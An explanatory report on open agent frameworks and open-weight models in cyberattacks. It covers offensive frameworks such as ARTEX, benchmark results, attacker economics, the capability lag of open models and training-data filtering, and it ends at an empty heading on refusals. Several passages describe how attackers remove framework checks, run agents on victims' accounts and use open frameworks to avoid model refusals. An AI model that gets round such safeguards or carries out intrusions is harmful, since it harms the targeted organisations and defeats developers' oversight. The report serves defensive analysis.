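# Open agent frameworks and open-weight models: what low barriers to use mean for attackers and defenders

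## What is an open agent framework, and which parts of it are open?

An open agent framework is freely downloadable software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. The model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, proposes a step. The framework carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. People use these frameworks to write code, answer messages and look after servers. In 2026 intruders also used them to break into networks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure among the victims.

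"Open" can refer to different parts of an agent system. Someone may have the framework's code but only rented access to a model, or may have the model but not its training data. The parts they have determine who can refuse them or cut them off.

### The layers of a running agent

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It retains nothing between calls, and it cannot open a file or visit a web page. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model is therefore not an agent until other software gives it at least a memory and some tools. That software is called a framework, harness or scaffold. In *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven such systems, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that Anthropic's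 documentation for its coding agent makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine what text it produces from any input text. Anyone with the weights file and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

The framework is ordinary program code that sends text to the model, reads the reply and acts on it. It acts through tools, such as a file reader, a web browser, a command line or a network scanner. Memory is the information the framework keeps so that it can send it to the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides memory into the text the model can take in at once, a scratchpad for the current task, and a database that lasts from one session to the next.

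Most frameworks also limit what the agent can do, and Gertler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A sandbox restricts what the agent's processes can access, and permission rules determine which actions within those bounds the agent can take without a person's approval. Even in a sound sandbox, an agent can wipe the one folder it has access to if the rules let it delete files without asking. Both limits are part of the framework, not the model, so anyone who can edit the framework can change them.

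The choice of framework can change results a great deal. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) scored 2% under the open-source framework OpenCode and 12% under Cursor, a commercial one, though the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. But a useful framework can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of those Barbaste and colleagues cover, has about 100 lines of code, and it scores in the same range on a standard test of software repair as systems a thousand times its size (though with different models). The basic loop is therefore easy to rebuild, and the labour goes into everything around it, such as error recovery, cost control, safety checks and ways of adding new tools.

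### One harmless loop

Suppose the owner of a small web server asks an agent whether any of the server's software is out of date. In the general pattern that *SkVM* (2026) describes, the agent receives the task, then repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and observes the result until the task is done.

1. The framework assembles a text from the owner's request, its own standing instructions and a list of the available tools: one reads the list of installed programs, one looks up security notices, one installs updates. It sends the text to the model.
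2. The model returns a short plan and a request to use the first tool. Nothing has happened on the server yet. The request is only text in an agreed format.
3. The framework checks the request against its permission rules, which allow reading. It runs the tool and gets back 300 program names with their version numbers.
4. It adds the list to the earlier text and sends the whole lot to the model again. The model's reply picks out a program three versions behind and requests the maker's security notices for it.
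5. The notices describe a flaw in the old version and a release that fixes it. With that added to the text, the model's next reply changes the plan and requests the update.
6. Here the permission rules call for a human. The framework pauses, the owner approves, the tool installs the update, and the framework reads back the new version number.
7. The model's next reply contains no tool request, only a summary for the owner. The framework ends the loop and saves a note from which next month's check can start.

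The model produced text four times. Ordinary code did everything that touched the server.

In security terms, the flaw in the old version is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone do what the system's owner never intended. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves identity to a computer. Privileged access is the power to change the system itself. The agent needed it to install the update, and intruders want it because it lets them do nearly anything else. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does.

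The same loop can attack someone else's server with little change to its design, provided it has tools for probing and breaking in. *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, a survey of hacking agents by the security company Resecurity, describes these agents as following the pattern of defensive AI systems, but aimed outward at targets.

### General-purpose and offensive frameworks

A general-purpose agent framework isn't built for one particular job. LangChain is a library that developers import to build their own agents, while OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are ready to run. Barbaste and colleagues reserve "framework" for libraries and call the ready-to-run kind "harnesses", but they find the distinction becoming less clear, since LangChain's maker now ships a harness too. In the broad sense, "agent framework" covers both.

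OpenClaw appeared in late 2025 as a personal assistant that people host themselves, according to *ClawMobile* (2026). The owner messages it over WhatsApp or Telegram. A central program called the gateway then gathers the chat history and the permitted tools, calls the model, and keeps running tools until the task succeeds or fails, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) says OpenClaw can reach the command line, the file system and the web browser. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, has a loop for improving its own skills, and in July 2026 it was the fastest-growing harness on the code-hosting site GitHub.

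An agentic offensive framework (AOF) includes hacking tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group used the term in the title of *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) at the end of October, and CISA used it a month later for frameworks that run on language models and automate stages of an attack.

These frameworks differ in how much they leave to a person. Resecurity describes PentestGPT as suggesting next steps and keeping notes while a human tester runs the tools. PentestGPT may also be able to work with little help, since it solved 101 of 104 web-hacking challenges in a 2026 comparison that the same survey cites. PentAGI runs the tools itself and, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), shows its operator the progress of the attack on a web page. HexStrike connects to other people's agents, such as Claude Code, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models.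 ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026, needs only a target and an objective. A planner agent splits the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out, and a shared graph stores what they find.

Their makers presented all of these as security testing tools. But authorisation is an agreement between a tester and a system's owner, and software has no good way to check that it exists. T3MP3ST, another open-source AOF, attempts a check by blocking contact with public addresses outside the target once the user has declared one. Resecurity points out that an attacker can remove or ignore this check. An attacker could also declare the victim as the target.

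An attacker doesn't need AOF either. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* retells a case from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker combined the general-purpose Hermes Agent with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The two families of framework differ mostly in their packaging.

In US government documents on this subject, "super intelligence" (SI) means AI. CISA's alert refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents", and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) notes that ARTEX has no "SI model" of its own. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among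 federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The technology industry usually uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, but the agencies are not claiming that ARTEX has such an intellect. Agencies follow the order unevenly, and one State Department page uses both terms.

### What "open" can mean

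Open-source code is a program's human-readable text under a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Without such a licence, code is not open source even if people can read it. Barbaste and colleagues, for example, could study Claude Code, which is not open source, because a snapshot of its source was in circulation. Users of an open-source framework can inspect it, repair it, or remove any checks its author put in. They can also make a fork, an independent copy of the project that remains available if the original is removed. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October 2026, but in November the FBI found it still spreading through forks and archived copies.

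Open weights are separate from open frameworks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further without the developer's knowledge. The training data and training code usually stay private. Fully open AI includes them as well. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models together with their training data. That helps researchers, who can search the data for the source of a model's behaviour or repeat the training. It adds little for someone who only wants to run the model, whether to protect a server or to attack one, because that person mainly needs to be able to download the weights.

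Official usage is looser than this. The FBI groups DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi as "open-source or Chinese-origin models". This label mixes licensing with country of origin (Grok comes from an American company, xAI) and leaves it unclear which versions anyone can download.

### Four combinations, and who can say no

An agent framework can work with different models. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) describes how ARTEX users can connect any model they choose, whether from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another provider. The framework can therefore be open while the model is closed, or the reverse.

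| Framework | Model | Example | Who can refuse or cut off the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Claude Code with Claude | Anthropic, at both layers |
| Open | Closed | ARTEX with Claude or GPT | The model's developer |
| Closed | Open-weight, on the user's hardware | Nebula Pro with a local model | The framework's vendor |
| Open | Open-weight, on the user's hardware | PentestGPT with a local model | Nobody, after the download |

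Once an open framework is released, its developer cannot stop other people from running it, so Autumn-27 cannot shut down a copy of ARTEX on someone else's machine. If that copy runs on Claude or GPT, Anthropic or OpenAI can still monitor the requests, refuse them and close the account. But the account may not belong to the attacker. T3MP3ST can work through a coding agent already installed on a computer, and Resecurity warns that an attacker could run it on a victim's subscription, in which case closing the account would cut off the victim.

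Closed frameworks that use open-weight models are harder to find. Nebula is the closest example. Its free edition puts an assistant in the tester's command line and works with models on the tester's own machine, and the commercial edition, Nebula Pro, adds autonomous testing. The vendor can refuse to sell or renew a licence, but no developer sees the individual requests when the model runs locally.

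Even with both layers open, the model may refuse a task, because training can build refusals into the weights. But no outside party is there to notice the attempt and close the user's account. The user can rephrase the request as often as they like, switch models or retrain the one they have.

All this assumes that users run the weights on their own hardware, but many use models hosted by companies that charge for access. These companies can read logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. They have less control, though, because a customer they turn away can use the same model through another host. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common choice on the attackers' ARTEX installations that investigators have analysed, partly because they cost little. How much control anyone has over those attackers depends on whether they use a hosted model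 or run it themselves.

A hospital with a two-person security team and an intruder with little training can both download the same agent framework and model weights without permission. What does each gain from free access to them?

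## Which barriers to attack and defence does an open framework lower?

The hospital's security team and the intruder face the same five barriers: skill, labour, money, access to a capable model, and permission. A free framework mainly lowers the skill and labour barriers, because it packages expert methods and runs them unattended. Open weights lower the barriers of model access and permission. Together they reduce the resources an attempt requires, so less valuable targets become worth attacking.

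### Skill: what a framework adds to a chat window

Anyone can ask a model in a chat window how to test a server. They then have to run the commands it suggests, paste back the output and notice when the advice has gone wrong, which takes experience. A framework runs the commands and returns the output to the model automatically. Better frameworks also build in some of the experience, usually by dividing the work.

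ARTEX's split between a planner, workers and a shared store of findings is typical. In *ALIoTh* (2026), a system for testing internet-connected devices, each worker specialises in one phase of an attack, and the planner reads the workers' shared report before choosing the next step.

Dividing the work helps partly because a model handles long texts badly. In a single conversation, the model has to process every earlier scan result and error message again at each turn. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which 108 commands left a history of 54,000 tokens (word fragments), including one output with more than 30,000 characters of file paths. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when text filled 60% of the model's capacity, and to 61% at 80%. By the third hour,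 the model may overlook a password it found in the first. If executors keep the details and pass on only conclusions, the planner's text stays short, and a shared record keeps the password available to every agent.

A framework can also give each agent only the reference notes its step needs, try several routes at once, and have a separate reviewer agent check progress. *MazeRunner* (2026) tested its system on five targets with different parts removed. Removing the reviewer agent hurt performance most, because the remaining agents kept working on dead ends.

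### One model, with and without a better framework

Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts to attack each one. An attempt succeeded if it reached at least one critical machine or data store. The model succeeded at least once in 3 networks when it had a command line and an expert's instructions, and in 37 when it used the Incalmo framework.

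In Incalmo, the model only names high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional code that the researchers wrote in advance carries them out. When they took the high-level tasks away, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks. When they replaced all of the code that carries out the tasks with model-driven agents, the system failed in all three networks they tried. Much of the skill therefore came from programmers, whose code anyone could download.

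The networks had no defenders and contained only known flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, later ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on a real university network of about 8,000 computers. Incalmo stalled while still surveying the network and found nothing, which they attributed to its rigid sequence of tasks.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with little money and no outside help. They started from an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, in a published framework. They tried five changes:

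- more attempts at each task
- more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign the framework's workflow

The main test was 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a contest for high-school students, in which a solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string. A single attempt solved 58% of them on average. Eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, which cost under $36, raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline. Rewriting the instructions helped most. Part of the gain arises because the higher score allowed several attempts, while the baseline allowed one. Retrying works on a local copy of a program, but a real login page may lock after a few wrong guesses.

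Those scores are now out of date, but the pattern still holds with much stronger models. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in three frameworks, with eight hours per task in each: a bare loop, the general-purpose OpenCode, and the paper's own multi-agent system, whose agents run on OpenCode.

| Tasks solved, out of 40 | Bare loop | OpenCode | DoGNAVY-Exploit |
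|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: capture-the-flag puzzles | 33 | 35 | 39 |
| CVE-Bench: real web flaws, with information about the flaw | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| CVE-Bench: the same flaws, without it | 20 | 26 | 39 |

These are single runs by the system's own developers, so a difference of one or two tasks means little. The gap between 26 and 39 is harder to dismiss, and it appears where the agent has to find the flaw itself. The developers' comparison on a larger benchmark, ExploitGym, is weaker evidence because their own experts chose which tasks to run.

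Wang and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time, using the newer GLM-5.3 on 40 ExploitGym tasks. The full system solved 30 tasks. It solved 18 without parallel agents, 24 without the staged plan, and 28 without shared memory. Removing the expert notes cut the score to 24 and raised the average cost per task from $8.61 to $15.90. The notes provide some of the guidance a beginner would get from an experienced colleague about which routes won't lead anywhere.

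Which part of a framework matters most depends on the length of the task. Deng and colleagues added parts to GPT-5.2 in stages. Better tools raised its score on 104 short web challenges from 54% to 68%, but on a simulated company network of five computers, the agent still took over only two. Adding a planner that estimates the difficulty of each route, and then a memory outside the conversation, raised the web score to 85% and the number of computers taken over to four. This system is a single agent, so a separate plan and record can help even without a team of agents.

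On short tasks, the advantage of one framework over another shrinks as models improve. Deng and colleagues found that five older frameworks scored between 27% and 39% on the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. *Cochise* (2026) describes how researchers in this field gradually replaced complex frameworks with simpler ones running better models. In ordinary software engineering, *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that frameworks help weak and middling models most, although some models are too weak to use a complex framework.

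The choice of framework still mattered on longer work. Lin and colleagues compared their own multi-agent framework, ARTEMIS, with a simpler one called CyAgent, using GPT-5 in both. On Cybench, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference they attribute to chance. On the university network, where they scored findings for severity and technical difficulty, ARTEMIS earned 53 points and CyAgent 19.

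Some parts of an attack stay hard even with a good framework. *Ulysses* (2026), which covers a framework for web exploits, reports success on 4 of 25 applications when the agent had to locate the flaw and on 10 when it was told the location. *RangeFactory* (2026) finds that agents often get into a first machine but then fail to extend their access. Deng and colleagues' agent failed on a machine with a custom protocol that has no public documentation. In a live hacking competition in 2025, it solved all eight easy and medium machines but neither of the two in the hardest class.

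A beginner therefore gains most on familiar kinds of target. Records of misuse are consistent with this. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The users' technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the company's risk score. But the score measures how worrying the misuse was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

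### Labour: what agents take over and what they leave

According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents can now map a program's components and entry points, decide where to look for vulnerabilities, propose possible flaws and test each one. Agents can also follow many leads in parallel. In the university test, ARTEMIS started a new sub-agent whenever a scan turned up something interesting, and ran up to eight at once. One of the ten human professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

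False alarms use up some of the saving. In one configuration, 82% of the findings ARTEMIS submitted were valid, and in the other, 55% were. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. An intruder can drop a false lead after one failed try, but the hospital's two-person team has to check every report and then fix the real flaws without interrupting equipment that patients depend on.

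Agents can take on some of the repair work too. In *EviRepair* (2026), separate agents examine different aspects of a flaw and exchange structured records, and a second group then writes the patch. Someone still has to test and install it. *The Threat Isn’t the Frontier Model* (2026), from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, notes that many of the flaws AI now finds don't have reliable patches yet.

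Attackers also still have work to do themselves. They have to choose a target, which these tests provide. Incalmo includes software for controlling compromised machines, but attackers must still obtain servers and accounts that don't lead back to them. After a break-in, they have to find a buyer for the data or negotiate a ransom, and then move the money.

Staying hidden is the least tested part of an attack. The simulated network in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) has no active defender, and neither do Incalmo's networks. At the university, the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a security team trying to stop it.

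### Access to a capable model, and permission to use it

A framework is of little use without a model that can follow its instructions. In 2025, Singer and colleagues got meaningful results only from closed models. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of known real-world flaws, while the eight open models exploited none. The scores for GLM-5.2 show how much open models have improved since.

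Open models are free to download but cost money to run. Recorded Future ran a small model with its safeguards removed on a $3,000 server and found that it couldn't produce even a simple piece of attack code. That model is weak by late-2026 standards. Quantization is also reducing hardware needs by storing a model's weights less precisely so that they fit in less memory. The strongest open models still need expensive machines or a hosting company. Wang and colleagues calculated their costs from hosted prices, so their figures don't show what running the model privately would cost.

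This matters more to the intruder than to the hospital. Recorded Future notes that using someone else's service makes an attacker easier to identify, while building a private system takes time and money. The hospital doesn't need to hide its identity, so it can rent a service unless it wants to keep details of its network in-house.

Permission comes from the model's developer and from the owner of the system under test. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic gives defenders access to sensitive uses through a verification programme. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't need the developer's approval. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that access restrictions give defenders time, but argues that lack of a framework won't hold back serious attackers, because published frameworks soon become a commodity.

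An open framework can reduce refusals even when the model is closed. In the university test, Claude Code and a research framework called MAPTA refused the task, although the university had authorised it. ARTEMIS ran the same underlying models without a refusal. Avoiding refusals therefore helps legitimate testers as well as intruders.

Anyone who downloads an open framework still needs the owner's permission to test a system with it. A hospital can authorise tests of its own network, but perhaps not of equipment that a supplier controls. An intruder who acts without permission risks prosecution, whatever the software costs.

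### Money: when an attack pays

Model charges per attempt are now small. *AutoPT* (2024) put them at about $0.02 per website, with a 41% success rate, compared with roughly $310 for a human tester. Incalmo's successful attacks on whole networks cost at most $15. Deng and colleagues report median costs from $0.18 for a short web challenge to $28.50 for the five-computer network. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that the framework also affects cost, with one framework costing three to four times as much per task as another when used with some models. None of these figures includes servers, staff time or the cost of turning access into money.

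A simple inequality shows why cheap attempts matter. An attack pays on average when

p × V > c + r

Here p is the chance of success, and V is what the attacker would gain from the target, minus the expense of collecting it. The cost of the attempt is c, and r is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The lowest value worth attacking is (c + r) / p.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 1,000 organisations, ten are worth $1,000,000 each to an attacker, 40 are worth $200,000 each, 150 are worth $30,000, 300 are worth $5,000 and 500 are worth $500. Let p be 5% for all of them and r be $50, the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000.

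| Cost per attempt | Lowest value worth attacking | Organisations worth attacking | Total spending | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $101,000 | 50 | $250,000 | 2.5 |
| $500 | $11,000 | 200 | $100,000 | 10 |
| $50 | $2,000 | 500 | $25,000 | 25 |

As the cost falls from $5,000 to $50, the attacker spends a tenth as much and breaks into ten times as many organisations. Expected profit rises much less, from about $650,000 to $1.15 million. The 300 organisations worth $5,000 each add only $45,000 of the increase. Few skilled criminals would do the work themselves for so little, but an automated system can attack these organisations unattended, so small organisations that were never worth an expert's time become targets.

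The number of targets worth attacking also depends on the success rate, the work needed after a break-in and the penalty. If the $50 agent succeeds only 1% of the time, the lowest value worth attacking rises to $10,000 and the number of worthwhile targets drops back to 200. It also drops to 200 if collecting the money takes $4,000 of work after each successful break-in, because the $5,000 targets are no longer profitable. With the penalty r at $50, the 500 smallest organisations aren't worth attacking even if the cost of an attempt, c, is zero.

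Real attackers can shift these numbers in their favour. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is well suited to repeated automated attempts because success is easy to recognise and the rewards can justify heavy spending on computing. An attacker who practises on a copy of the victim's software raises p before attacking the real system.

### When an audit pays

The hospital can use the same inequality to decide whether to pay for a security audit. Here p is the chance that the audit prevents a serious break-in, and V is the loss that the break-in would cause. The cost c includes the staff time to check and fix what the audit finds. The risk r is the expected damage from the audit itself, such as an outage.

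Again with illustrative numbers, suppose a break-in would cost the hospital $1,000,000 and an audit has a 1% chance of preventing one, which makes the audit worth $10,000. A consultancy charges $15,000. Checking and repairs take 40 hours at $60 an hour, or $2,400, and the risk of an outage adds $500. The total is $17,900, so the hospital doesn't buy the audit.

An agent might do the testing for $300, close to the $291 that Lin and colleagues paid for 16 hours of their cheaper ARTEMIS configuration. The total cost would then fall to $3,200, and the audit would be worth the money even if the agent were only half as likely as the consultants to prevent a break-in. But if the two-person team has no time to repair anything, p is zero and an audit isn't worth buying at any price.

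Staff time now makes up three-quarters of the audit's cost, and a free framework does little to reduce it. For a small clinic with $100,000 at stake, the same audit is worth $1,000 but would still cost $2,900 if the agent and the model were free.

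## How capable are downloadable models at security work, and do their safeguards hold?

The calculations for the hospital and the intruder both include p, the chance that an attempt works, which depends on the model inside the framework. By December 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by three to four months on general tests and by roughly four to seven months on security tests. Their safeguards hardly slowed the government testers who tried them.

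### How many months behind?

Analysts measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first matched an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

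The lag has varied without a clear trend. At release it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and was 175 days behind.

Other measures give similar figures. Open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

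The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

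### What the security tests ask of a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test new models. Much of their security testing uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks, but every test leaves out part of a real intrusion.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
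| AISI's narrow tasks | Solve 70 separate exercises in finding flaws, exploiting them, taking programs apart and breaking codes | Joining the steps into one attack; only eight exercises are at expert level |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers | Getting in to begin with; defenders; any penalty for setting off alarms |
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working exploits | Finding the flaw; everything after the break-in |
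| AISI's newer ranges | Complete an attack on a network with antivirus software and other basic protection | Human defenders |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI used these two results to estimate that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

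AISI is less confident in the range result. It has fewer ranges than exercises, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. A better framework might help a model keep track of its plan, as Deng and colleagues' experiments with planning and memory suggest. AISI also didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

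Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint test, AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. K3 never reached the top level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that level for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

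The choice of test matters even more for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real software, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it half a year behind on an index that combines several security benchmarks. An index is the safer guide here because individual tests can mislead. Epoch AI reports that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, looked similar in early comparisons because both scored close to the maximum on the tests in use.

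Researchers have also tested GLM-5.3 on real, current software. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before the update reaches users, so a fix can reveal a flaw while users are still exposed to it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model such fixes, and it built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. The model didn't have to find the flaws itself, but a browser with 200 million users is still a much harder target than a practice network.

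In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a June model to which Anthropic restricts access (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

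Moonshot published Kimi's weights five months after Mythos 5 was released, a lag within the range AISI had measured in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while open models have become more capable. Open models are therefore improving about as fast as the closed frontier. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

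For someone planning an intrusion, the gap may already be smaller than these figures indicate. AISI and CAISI switch off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capability, but ordinary customers don't get that version. An open model that will probably comply may be more useful to an intruder than a closed model that may block the request and report the account, even if the open model is several months behind.

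### What filtering took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept the general programming material. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability.

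To measure how much it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. The models had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
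| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The remaining 47.7 came from everything else Moonshot did to improve the model.

Percentage points understate the effect of filtering, because gains are harder to make near the top of a scale. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The odds of success give a fairer comparison. K3 solved one task for every two it failed, so its odds were 0.5. The odds were 9.5 for the unfiltered K3.1 Pro and 4.3 for the filtered release. The upgrade multiplied the odds by 19, and filtering then divided them by 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, filtering undid 27% of the gain.

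Another way to judge the size of the cut is to convert it into time. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days later. If hacking skill grew steadily over that period, filtering set it back by 16 days measured in percentage points, or 27 days measured in odds. Both figures are rough, but they are short compared with the months-long gap between open and closed models.

Filtering might have had more effect if Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro from scratch. Instead, Moonshot built it by training K3 much further, so it may have retained whatever hacking knowledge K3 already contained.

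Moonshot narrowly met its aim on its own test. The released version scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, while the unfiltered version would have beaten it. But AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

The cuts affect defenders too. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that uses K3.1 Pro to inspect its software gets the same weakened model as an intruder does.

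### Why filtering may suit biology better

Filtering training data has a better record in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after screening out text related to biological threats. The models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they largely resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after training failed far sooner.

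The text that O'Brien and colleagues removed contains specialised facts that few other tasks require. A model that has never read the result of a laboratory experiment can't easily work it out. Exploiting software depends much more on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, predicting how it will handle strange input and finding out why something failed. Moonshot could hardly remove those skills from a model it sells for coding. An agent can also practise on a copy of a program and learn from each failure within seconds, while a biologist needs a laboratory and a lot of time.

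O'Brien and colleagues also found a weakness that matters more in security. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Agent frameworks routinely supply information this way, as Wang and colleagues' framework does with its expert notes, so they can put back some of what a filter removes.

Kimi K3's training data may have been accidentally filtered of most hacking material. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and Fable's answers would contain little about them. If so, the weakness didn't last. Three months later, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test, even though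 hacking material had been deliberately left out of its training data.

### Do refusals hold?

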